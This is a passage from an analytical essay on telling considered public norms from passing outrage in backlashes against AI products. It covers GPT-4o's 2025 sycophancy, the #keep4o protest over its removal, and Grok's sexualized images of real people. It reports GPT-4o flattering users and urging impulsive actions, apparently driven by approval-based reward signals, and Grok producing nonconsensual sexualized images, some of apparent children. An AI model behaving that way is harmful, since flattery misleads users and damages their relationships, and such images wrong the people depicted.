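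This freedom to revise makes the marker harder to use, because people can also adjust a principle to justify what they already wanted to say. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported a similar effect even among professional philosophers. The order in which the philosophers saw a set of moral dilemmas affected both their judgments and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. That order is no reason to accept or reject a principle, so the philosophers had not learned anything from it. Because people may likewise fit a principle to their reaction, one they first state during a backlash can't serve as a prior principle.

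Suppose a man said last year that an assistant may use anything its user has agreed to share. This year it repeats something he once told it about a friend's illness, and he now says that the user's consent isn't enough. He may have learned something. His friend never agreed to anything, and his earlier principle took no account of people in her position. He may also just be angry with the company. An interviewer can look for several signs:

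- He can name the feature of the case that changed his mind, and people who don't know which company is involved agree that it matters.
- He applies the new principle to an assistant he likes, and to conveniences he would have to give up himself.
- He still endorses it some months later, and it correctly predicts what he says about the next case.

An exception that covers only one company or one politician is probably a rationalization. The last sign takes the longest to check but is the hardest to fake, so the developer should record the man's new principle in his own words, with the date, and use it as his prior principle in the next backlash.

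## The four markers applied to three backlashes

The developer of the invented assistant could order any survey it needed, but researchers studying real backlashes usually start after the protest has begun and have to rely on posts, usage figures and experiments designed for another purpose. Two of the three cases below concern the same model, GPT-4o, which drew complaints in April 2025 because it flattered people and again that August because OpenAI removed it. The third concerns the sexualized pictures of real people that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced around the start of 2026.

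### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon found that ChatGPT praised almost anything they proposed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised impractical and even harmful ideas, and that AI experts and former executives were objecting along with ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to flatter and agree is usually called sycophancy.

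OpenAI thinks changes in training caused the flattery. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

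Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the good ratings. Late on Sunday it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch the wrong decision. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

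OpenAI therefore had favorable ratings from test users and complaints from users after the launch, and had to decide which to believe.

### Liking flattery and objecting to it

Later experiments confirm that people like flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong, then saw an AI's answer that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. Participants in both rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

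The same participants became more convinced that they, or the person in the story, had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Part of the higher rating may come from a dislike of criticism, since the other answer in the first experiment told people they were wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled AIs: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest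 to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

This preference doesn't wear off quickly, either. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which everyone except a no-AI group discussed personal matters with one of these AIs every other day. Those with the flattering AI felt better understood from the start, and the feeling grew over time. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others.

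People's liking for flattery lasts at least three weeks, but nobody knows how long the objection to it lasted, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and no panel seems to have followed the people who complained. A developer that relied on persistence alone would therefore favor the flattering model. Persistence can show that a reaction is stable, but a stable reaction may still be a preference rather than a considered norm.

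The two reactions are compatible. Someone who gives a thumbs-up is expressing a momentary preference about one answer to his own question. Someone who complains is usually judging how an assistant ought to treat people, so the complaint at least has the form of a norm. A man can enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant and still think that an assistant shouldn't say so when the plan is bad.

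That doesn't show the complaint was considered. Many people made it within days, after seeing the most ridiculous examples that others had collected. They might have taken it back if someone had pointed out that a lonely person could find the praise comforting. But people who rate flattery highly usually don't know what it does to their judgment, so their ratings are no better informed than the complaint.

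There is some evidence about what people say they want when nobody is flattering them. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to rate the importance of different kinds of support from an AI or from someone close to them. People rated emotional support and recognition of their strengths as much more important when they came from a person, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Their stated preference for AI support was therefore closer to advice than to praise, though many people in the other study chose praise.

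People can also recognize flattery when asked to look for it, though this doesn't mean they disapprove of it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for the highly sycophantic chatbots was higher than about 99 percent of the ratings for the others.

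The missing experiment would tell participants, after three weeks with the flattering AI, that its developer had designed it to agree with them and that such agreement makes people less willing to apologize. They would then say which AI they wanted to continue with, and separately whether an assistant used by everyone should agree with people by default. If most still wanted the flatterer for themselves but answered no to the second question, both the preference and the objection would have survived reflection. Until someone runs this experiment, the complaint is the better candidate for the considered reaction, mainly because the people giving high ratings lacked a fact that most of them would probably want to know.

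No one has compared the reactions of groups with different stakes. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, observed that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That suggests letting users choose how agreeable their assistant is, which would be a good answer to a clash of preferences. But it wouldn't help a friend or partner who is waiting for an apology after a quarrel with a user. These people also have a stake in the assistant's behavior, and they may not use ChatGPT at all.

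The evidence on prior principles is better. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the complaints matched the company's own published rule. In the March 2024 survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, a year before the update, Americans rated accuracy as the most important reason for adjusting an AI's output. That standard rules out calling a bad plan brilliant, but it gives much less reason to object when an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel, where there may be no fact to get wrong. The older human standard against flattery covers that case better. Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend around the year 100, evidently without needing to persuade his readers that the distinction mattered.

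### The removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the date on January 29. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second backlash in the days before the retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

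OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' tone. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is small, but it depends on who counts as a user. OpenAI appears to have included people on the free version, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. Even 0.1 percent can be a lot of people. For a service with 500 million users, it is half a million, or about 80 times as many as posted under the hashtag in eight months. The figure also counts only people who preferred the old model enough to select it, so it would miss anyone who had happily moved to GPT-5 but still thought that OpenAI had treated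 the others badly.

The largest study of the protest is Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, which covers 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts using categories that Wu had developed. About 40 percent of the posts with enough content to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes, and each of these could count toward two kinds of reason. The reasons divided as follows:

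| Reason | Share of all reasons given |
|---|---|
| Trust and relationship, or style of interaction | 41% |
| Users' rights, or public value and ethics | 33% |
| No equivalent replacement | 17% |
| Personal support and shared history | 7% |
| Other | 1% |

These percentages are shares of reasons, not of people. The average account posted nearly ten times, and a few very active users could have shifted the percentages substantially. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons against one human coder, on only 200 posts. The coder and the majority of five language models had an agreement score of 0.59 on whether a post appealed to users' rights, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not checked the sorting of people's demands in the same way.

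The demands are still the most useful part of Wu's data. Of the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, 19 percent asked only for continued access to GPT-4o, 58 percent asked only for other things, and 23 percent asked for both. The most common other demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. Users also wanted control over which model they used, and fair notice and adequate replacements when one was retired. Although the hashtag named GPT-4o, many posts demanded something that OpenAI could have granted while retiring the model.

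### From grief to a claim about rights

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined how the two kinds of complaint relate in 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people wrote as if a friend had died, while others wrote that they had built a business around the model's behavior and had lost it without warning.

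Lai argues that such private losses became a collective protest because OpenAI had taken away people's choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights (27.7 percent, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. This fits reactance, a theory in psychology that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom try to win it back.

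But the posts can't show that the loss of choice caused the protest, as Lai acknowledges. Someone who already thinks in terms of rights will describe the same event as something OpenAI "forced" on her. The pattern also depends on very few posts. Of the 41 that stated the loss of choice explicitly but without coercive language, 14.6 percent mentioned rights, about the same share as among posts that mentioned little or no loss. Of the 31 most strongly worded posts, 51.6 percent did, or 16 posts, which a handful of people could have written.

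To gauge how much the ChatGPT update upset people, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared it with an earlier update to Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update.

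| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Users of both Replika and ChatGPT wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20 percent of these posts on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. De Freitas points out that a mention of mental health in a post is not a diagnosis, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. The rise in negative posts may also partly reflect a change in who was posting, because unhappy users had more reason to visit the forum than contented ones.

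Grief on this scale is a reason for a developer to be careful, whatever norm people hold. But it is weak evidence of a norm, since people also grieve when nobody has done anything wrong. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same update, found that users also expressed anger and disgust at the company, asked for refunds and pointed out that they had paid for the app. These complaints are closer to a standard, because users thought that a company shouldn't take away what it had sold them. Replika's maker apparently found the objection at least partly reasonable, because the next month it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

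### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many #keep4o users said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. If they were mistaken, correcting them would be a simple way to test whether they still objected once they knew the facts. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, such as one with a grieving person and one with a teenager who had self-harmed, and ran each five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated system scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

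| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger, but also more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. Early in the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

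Keeman and Keeman's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that users misdiagnosed what had changed. A language model scored the answers with a tool from the first author's company, and no human rated them. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to do better than another. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. And the scores measured empathy as a clinician would define it, whereas users may have missed GPT-4o's jokes, enthusiasm or flattery. OpenAI treated the complaint about warmth as real and changed its later models in response.

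A developer could have interviewers show objectors the study's self-harm results and ask whether they still think OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o available to everyone, though nobody seems to have done this. Some objectors would probably limit their demand to adults, or to people who had seen a warning.

### Keeping one model, or having notice and a choice

The wish to keep GPT-4o should be judged separately from the claim that users deserve notice and choice, because someone can hold either without the other.

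On persistence, the protest lasted for all eight months of Wu's data, but posting rose and fell with OpenAI's announcements and peaked around the retirement in February 2026. It's unclear from the totals whether the same people came back. Counting the accounts that posted in both August and February would come closest to a panel study, though it would miss everyone who had given up.

The two removals are also a rough natural experiment, because OpenAI gave almost no notice in August and about two weeks in February. If people had objected mainly to the lack of notice, the February protest should have been smaller, but it was larger. The obvious explanation is that many of them wanted the model itself. But two weeks may also have seemed far too short to people who had spent a year and a half getting used to the model, and by February the movement was better organized and the removal looked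 final. The comparison is therefore evidence that lack of notice wasn't the main grievance, but it doesn't show that users didn't care about notice.

There are no data on whether people would still hold either claim after reflection, or on whether groups with different stakes agree. A developer could easily test the second point by asking people who prefer the newer models whether a company should warn users and offer a transition before it removes a model. These users gain nothing from GPT-4o's return and might even be worse off if running it takes resources from the newer models. Their agreement would be good evidence of a considered norm about notice. They would be much less likely to agree that OpenAI must keep GPT-4o indefinitely.

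The claims also differ in how well prior principles support them. Wu cites research on software that other programs depend on, which recommends warning developers and pointing them to an alternative before removing anything. A 2019 European Union directive on digital services applies a similar idea to consumers. If a company makes a continuing service significantly worse for a customer, it must give reasonable notice and let the customer cancel without charge, unless it lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. Someone who had read only this directive could have predicted the complaint about the sudden removal in August, but could not have derived a duty to keep GPT-4o, because the directive allows a company to let customers cancel instead. Like any law, the directive is only indirect evidence of what the public thinks.

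Another test of consistency is how the #keep4o accounts responded when OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). People who believe users deserve a choice of model should have objected to this too, even if they never liked GPT-5.1. If the accounts were silent, most of them were probably defending a favorite model. Wu's collection runs to the end of March but contains only posts with the #keep4o hashtag, so checking their response would take a separate search.

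### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy for any user to have Grok alter a picture someone else had posted. Many users told Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok did so and often published the result as a reply to the original post, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the pictures showed children.

Using a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' instructions, so its total includes images of invented people and perhaps of people who had consented. It has also long opposed X, which once sued it. But even if only a small fraction of the three million images showed real people who had not consented,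 there would be many victims.

X first responded on January 9, 2026, by limiting the feature on its platform to paying subscribers. This made critics angrier, and the British prime minister's office complained that it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Their reaction suggests that they thought each picture wronged the woman in it, because a restriction that reduced the number of pictures should have satisfied some of them if they had merely been tired of seeing them. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualized images in many cases, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

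Governments acted unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations the same month. The European Commission began formal proceedings against X on January 26. In February, Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry, and Britain brought into force a law, passed the year before, against creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

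That law is part of the evidence on prior principles, which is the strongest evidence in this case. Sharing sexual deepfakes was already a crime in England and Wales. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 had made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. xAI's own policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reported experiments in which American participants overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for pornographic deepfakes of people who had not consented.

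The fit is imperfect because many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis rather than nudity. The American law covers images that show uncovered private parts or sexual acts, so a picture of a clothed woman altered to show her in a bikini generally falls outside it. The principle behind the law, that nobody may sexually display another person without their consent, also covers the bikini pictures. Anyone writing down a prediction in advance would have had to specify whether it was based on the law or the principle.

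A reversal test can help identify the principle. During the backlash, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Someone who objects to Grok's pictures because they are indecent should object to that one too, but someone who objects because the women had not consented has no reason to, since Musk published it himself. A survey could show one random group the picture of Musk and another a similar picture of a man who had not agreed, and compare their responses.

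The evidence of reflective endorsement is only indirect. Kugler and Pace told some participants that a deepfake carried a label identifying it as fictional, which is a close test of the defense that everybody knows Grok's pictures are fake. The label made other kinds of deepfake seem considerably less wrong, but not the pornographic ones, so the risk of deceiving viewers was evidently not why participants objected to those. No comparable result seems to exist for the drawbacks of a strict filter, such as refused requests from swimwear companies or from people editing their own holiday pictures. X's critics and their opponents, including Musk, also argued over whether governments were using the scandal as an excuse for censorship, and a fair briefing would have to include that argument.

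As for agreement across groups, both US parties supported the earlier law, the Take It Down Act, which passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate unanimously. The difference between women and men in the British survey described earlier concerned fear of becoming a target rather than whether the behavior is wrong. But comparisons by sex, age or party don't isolate the people who wanted the pictures. In a 2024 paper, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, who on the whole considered deepfake pornography harmful. Nearly 300 respondents (1.8 percent) admitted to behavior such as making or sharing it, which is enough people to find out whether even they think it is wrong. If many of them do, self-interest can't explain their answer.

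Pollsters should also ask separately about images of adults and images of children. Sexual images of children are illegal nearly everywhere, and almost nobody defends them. A question about "sexualized images of women and children" would therefore get a nearly unanimous answer that reveals little about what people think of the images of adults.

On persistence, no survey panel appears to have followed the people who objected in January, but the same complaint had come up before. In January 2024, fake pornographic pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and caused an outcry, and in 2025 journalists reported that Grok would undress women in photos on request. An objection that recurs over two years and against different tools is unlikely to be a reaction to one week's headlines, though it could come from different people each time.

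The table shows the evidence for each marker, with the two claims about GPT-4o's removal on separate rows.

| Objection | Persistence | Reflective endorsement | Agreement across stakes groups | Prior principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant shouldn't flatter its users | No data; liking for flattery lasted three weeks | No direct data; people choose flattery without knowing its effects | No data | Good: OpenAI's own rule, an earlier survey on accuracy, an old human norm |
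| OpenAI should keep GPT-4o | Eight months of posts, but no panel; few users still chose the model | No data | No data | None found |
| Users deserve notice and a choice | Part of the same eight months of posts; more notice did not reduce the protest | No data | No data | Fair: software practice and EU consumer law |
| Grok shouldn't sexualize real people without consent | No panel; similar outcries since 2024 | Indirect: labeling pornographic deepfakes as fictional didn't excuse them | Strong across US parties in Congress; no data on people who wanted the images | Strong: laws, xAI's policy and earlier experiments |

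## Combining the markers into a judgment

None of the objections in the table has good evidence for all four markers, mostly because nobody collected it. Most developers will also have only partial evidence, so they need a rule for deciding with it. They could require all four markers, add the markers up into a score, or use each marker to update the probability that the backlash expresses a considered norm.

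Invented figures make these rules easier to compare. Suppose a developer believes that 30 percent of backlashes have a considered norm behind them, and that the markers appear this often:

| Marker | With a considered norm | Without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Reflective endorsement | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Agreement across stakes groups | 60% | 20% | 3 |
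| Consistency with prior principles | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. It measures how many times more probable the marker is if a considered norm exists than if it doesn't. A marker with a ratio of 1 is useless because it appears equally often either way.

### All four markers, a score or a probability

If the markers appear independently, all four occur together in 29 percent of backlashes that express a considered norm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75) and in about 0.5 percent of the others. A developer that requires all four will almost never change its system because of a passing irritation, but it will ignore about 70 percent of considered norms. It is especially likely to miss objections to harms that fall on a few people, which may never win agreement from everyone else, and objections to truly new behavior, which have no earlier principle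 to match. Requiring all four markers suits only changes that would be disastrous if they proved unwarranted.

A score is less strict. The developer might give an objection one point for each marker and change its system at three points. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts did. But a count gives zero points both for a failed test and for a test nobody ran. Suppose an objection persists and matches an earlier principle, which gives it two points. On the invented figures, the probability that it expresses a considered norm is 68 percent if nobody has tested for reflection or agreement, but only 21 percent if it failed both tests.

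The developer gets those percentages by updating a starting probability, or prior, of 30 percent that a considered norm exists. It first converts the prior into odds by dividing it by the probability that no such norm exists, which gives 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each marker it finds, and converts the new odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the new odds.

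| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 30% |
| Persistence (× 2) | 0.86 | 46% |
| Reflective endorsement (× 4) | 3.43 | 77% |
| Agreement (× 3) | 10.3 | 91% |
| Consistency (× 2.5) | 25.7 | 96% |

Failing a test lowers the odds that a backlash expresses a considered norm. Twenty percent of considered norms fail the reflection test, compared with 80 percent of other objections, so failing it multiplies the odds by 0.25. Failing to find agreement multiplies them by only 0.5, because 40 percent of considered norms lack it, compared with 80 percent of other objections. If nobody ran a test, the odds don't change.

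Updating is therefore the best of the three rules, but it can also be done as a form of scoring, because adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A developer that finds odds awkward could give each marker points in proportion to the logarithm of its ratio, subtract points for failed tests, and start from a negative total because most backlashes don't express a considered norm.

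### Nobody knows the real ratios

Nobody appears to have estimated these ratios for backlashes against AI, so the 96 percent is no more reliable than the invented figures behind it. Estimating them would require a large collection of past backlashes and an independent way to tell which ones expressed a considered norm. The obvious test, whether people still held the objection years later after thinking about it, isn't independent because it relies on two of the markers being evaluated.

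The nearest available figures are for opinions about public policy. In the Dutch panel that Dias analyzed, 84.4 percent of principled opinions and 70.7 percent of unprincipled ones stayed on the same side, a ratio of 1.2 instead of the invented 2. With that ratio, persistence alone would raise a prior of 30 percent to 34 percent. A change of side has a ratio of about 0.5 (15.6 percent divided by 29.3) and would lower the prior to 19 percent, so on these data it is stronger evidence against a considered norm than persistence is for one. The figures concern individuals' views on subjects like asylum, and an opinion that fits someone's values isn't necessarily a considered norm. Still, they are a reason not to give persistence a high ratio just because it seems impressive.

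A developer that is unsure of the ratios can run the calculation with several sets of them. Halving all four in the example lowers the result from 96 to 62 percent. If the developer would make the same decision at both figures, it doesn't need better ratios. The prior matters less when the evidence is strong. With a prior of 10 percent and the original ratios, the developer would still reach 87 percent.

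### Markers with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the markers are independent once we know whether a backlash expresses a considered norm. For example, among backlashes that don't express one, those that persist must be no more likely than the others to match an earlier principle. This assumption will often fail for real backlashes, because one cause can produce several markers.

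Suppose a political party takes up the complaint against the assistant's memory. Its supporters will keep objecting out of party loyalty, which Dias found predicts stable opinions better than values do. If 80 percent of party-backed backlashes persist whether or not they express a considered norm, the ratio for persistence drops to 1, from 2. The party may also have campaigned on privacy for years, so its supporters' objections will match what they said before, even if they were only repeating the party's line both times. If 60 percent of party-backed objections that don't express a considered norm match an earlier principle, instead of 30 percent, the ratio for consistency drops to 1.25, from 2.5.

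With ratios of 1, 4, 3 and 1.25, the odds are 6.4 and the probability is 87 percent, down from 96. The probability that no considered norm exists has more than tripled, from 4 to 13 percent. The adjustment matters more when there is less other evidence. If the developer had evidence only of persistence and consistency, allowing for the party would reduce the probability from 68 to 35 percent.

If a single false story made people object, kept them objecting and persuaded every stakes group, then several markers provide little more evidence than one. The developer can avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly by taking the markers in order and assessing each in light of those already found. After finding persistence, for example, it should estimate how much more often persistent backlashes show consistency when they express a considered norm than when they don't. These estimates are still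 guesses, but making them requires thinking about what the markers have in common.

### When to change the system

The decision depends on both the probability and the harm each possible mistake would do. At 56 percent, a developer might reasonably add a permission request but not delete a feature that people depend on. C1 is the harm from making an unwarranted change, including what users lose when the behavior disappears. C2 is the harm from ignoring a considered norm, including what people continue to suffer.

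If p is the probability that a considered norm exists, leaving the system alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Changing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Changing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the mathematics in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the original threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Substituting C2 for B and C1 for H gives the formula above.

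Suppose the developer's only evidence is agreement across stakes groups. With the invented figures, the odds that the backlash expresses a considered norm are 0.43 × 3, or 1.29, which is a probability of 56 percent. If ignoring a considered norm would be four times as bad as making an unwarranted change, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, and the developer should act. An example might be adding a permission request that prevents the assistant from exposing someone's illness. If an unwarranted change would be four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent and the developer should not act. An example might be removing reminders that people with failing memories need, to spare others mild embarrassment.

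With a threshold of 20 percent, many changes will turn out to have been unnecessary, including about four in five of those near the threshold. That is the right result if the harms of changing and not changing have been weighed correctly, just as a doctor may give a safe drug to many healthy people to avoid missing a dangerous infection. But doctors rarely use the model, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, and its thresholds have often looked implausibly different from the ones they act on. This may be partly because the original version did not explicitly account for how patients value harms and benefits. A developer has the same problem, because it will feel its engineering costs more keenly than a bystander's humiliation. It should therefore estimate the harms to users and third parties separately from its own costs, and ask those people how serious the harms are.

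Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the costs. A developer would do this if it treated 50,000 cancellations as evidence of a considered norm and then added the lost revenue to C2. That revenue is lost whether or not the customers were expressing a considered norm, so it isn't a cost of ignoring one. The loss may still be a commercial reason to change the system, and the developer should say so plainly.

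### Interim changes while evidence arrives

Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, for doctors who can order another test. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision.

A developer who puts the probability that a backlash expresses a considered norm at 56 percent might next run a reflection test. If the objection passes, the probability rises to 84 percent, and if it fails, it falls to 24 percent. The test is useful if the developer needs a probability of at least 80 percent to change the AI's behavior, because the result will decide whether to make the change. If the threshold is 20 percent, the developer should make the change whatever the result, and waiting for more research would only prolong the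 harm.

Persistence takes months to measure, but an interim change can limit the harm in the meantime. For example, the developer might turn the assistant's memory off by default for eight weeks and let anyone who needs it turn it back on. Users would lose much less than if the developer removed the feature, so C1 would be much lower for this decision. If the two losses over the eight weeks are about equal, the threshold is 50 percent. A probability of 56 percent would then justify the interim change but not permanent removal.

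This works only if the developer can undo the change, as it can with a setting. It can't restore conversations it has deleted, and users who have moved their work elsewhere may not return. Waiting may also do permanent harm. People who saved a sexualized picture of a woman from Grok will still have it after the company finishes its research, so harms of that kind call for an immediate stop.

Temporary measures also tend to become permanent because nobody has a reason to revisit them. In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), the British judge Patrick Devlin remarked that a law that seems arbitrary loses respect once the moral indignation behind it subsides. A rule a developer adopts in a hurry faces the same risk. When the developer announces the change, it should give an end date and say what results would lead it to keep or reverse the new setting.

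### What the criteria for a moral panic add

Sociologists have been working on the opposite problem, how to recognize public alarm that exceeds its cause. Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a book on the British reaction to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, distinguishes Cohen's British model from an American one by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, whose 1994 book Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, calls the standard text. Garland lists their five criteria, which overlap only partly with the four markers:

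| Criterion for a moral panic | Relation to the markers |
|---|---|
| Concern: reported conduct causes anxiety | None, since every backlash involves concern |
| Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils | None |
| Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified | Resembles agreement across groups |
| Disproportionality: people exaggerate the conduct or the threat | None |
| Volatility: the panic appears suddenly and can fade as fast | The opposite of persistence |

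Consensus is an awkward criterion because broad agreement counts toward both a considered norm and a moral panic. We can tell them apart only by looking at who agrees and why. In a panic, most people can agree because they have heard the same alarming stories and have nothing to lose from a crackdown on an unpopular group. The agreement marker therefore depends on whether people who benefit from the behavior also object, preferably with information of their own. In *Morální panika a její kritici*, a Czech review of the debate, Slačálek likewise concludes that sociologists need to rethink consensus as a defining feature of panics.

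None of the markers covers disproportionality, and sociologists disagree about whether anyone can measure it. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, defends the concept with the example of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966, the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. The following year, *Science* published a weak study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes. The claim spread nationwide, while a careful refutation in 1971 received much less attention. Alcohol does harm fetuses, yet it caused far less alarm. Goode concludes that people reacted more strongly to LSD than to things at least as dangerous, not that LSD was harmless.

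Goode points out that his critics contradict themselves when they argue both that nobody can measure disproportion and that the reaction to LSD was proportionate. But Slačálek also has a point when he says that science can't determine what reaction is due. Researchers can show that people object more to one behavior than to another. To call the difference disproportionate, they also have to decide that the two are equally bad, which is a moral judgment.

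A developer can make the same kind of comparison without claiming to measure proportion exactly. Phone apps that display old photos also bring up the past without being asked. If people furious about the assistant's memory are content with those apps, an interviewer can ask them what the difference is. They might reasonably reply that a photo app never mentions a divorce in front of colleagues. Goode's clues to a panic, which include false stories, rare outcomes cited as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague", can also prompt a closer look. Since online outrage often looks bigger than it is, a developer shouldn't treat such language alone as proof of a panic.

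### Accuracy, proportion and costs as further markers

The developer should check a complaint's factual accuracy before the calculation rather than include it among the ratios, because accuracy bears on whether a norm applies to the system, not whether people hold it. Accuracy is the most tempting addition because it is quick to check. The developer may be able to tell from its own logs within a day whether the assistant revealed one user's secrets to another. If it didn't, the developer should correct the story, but the norm behind the objection may still be sound, since people would be right to reject an assistant that did reveal secrets.

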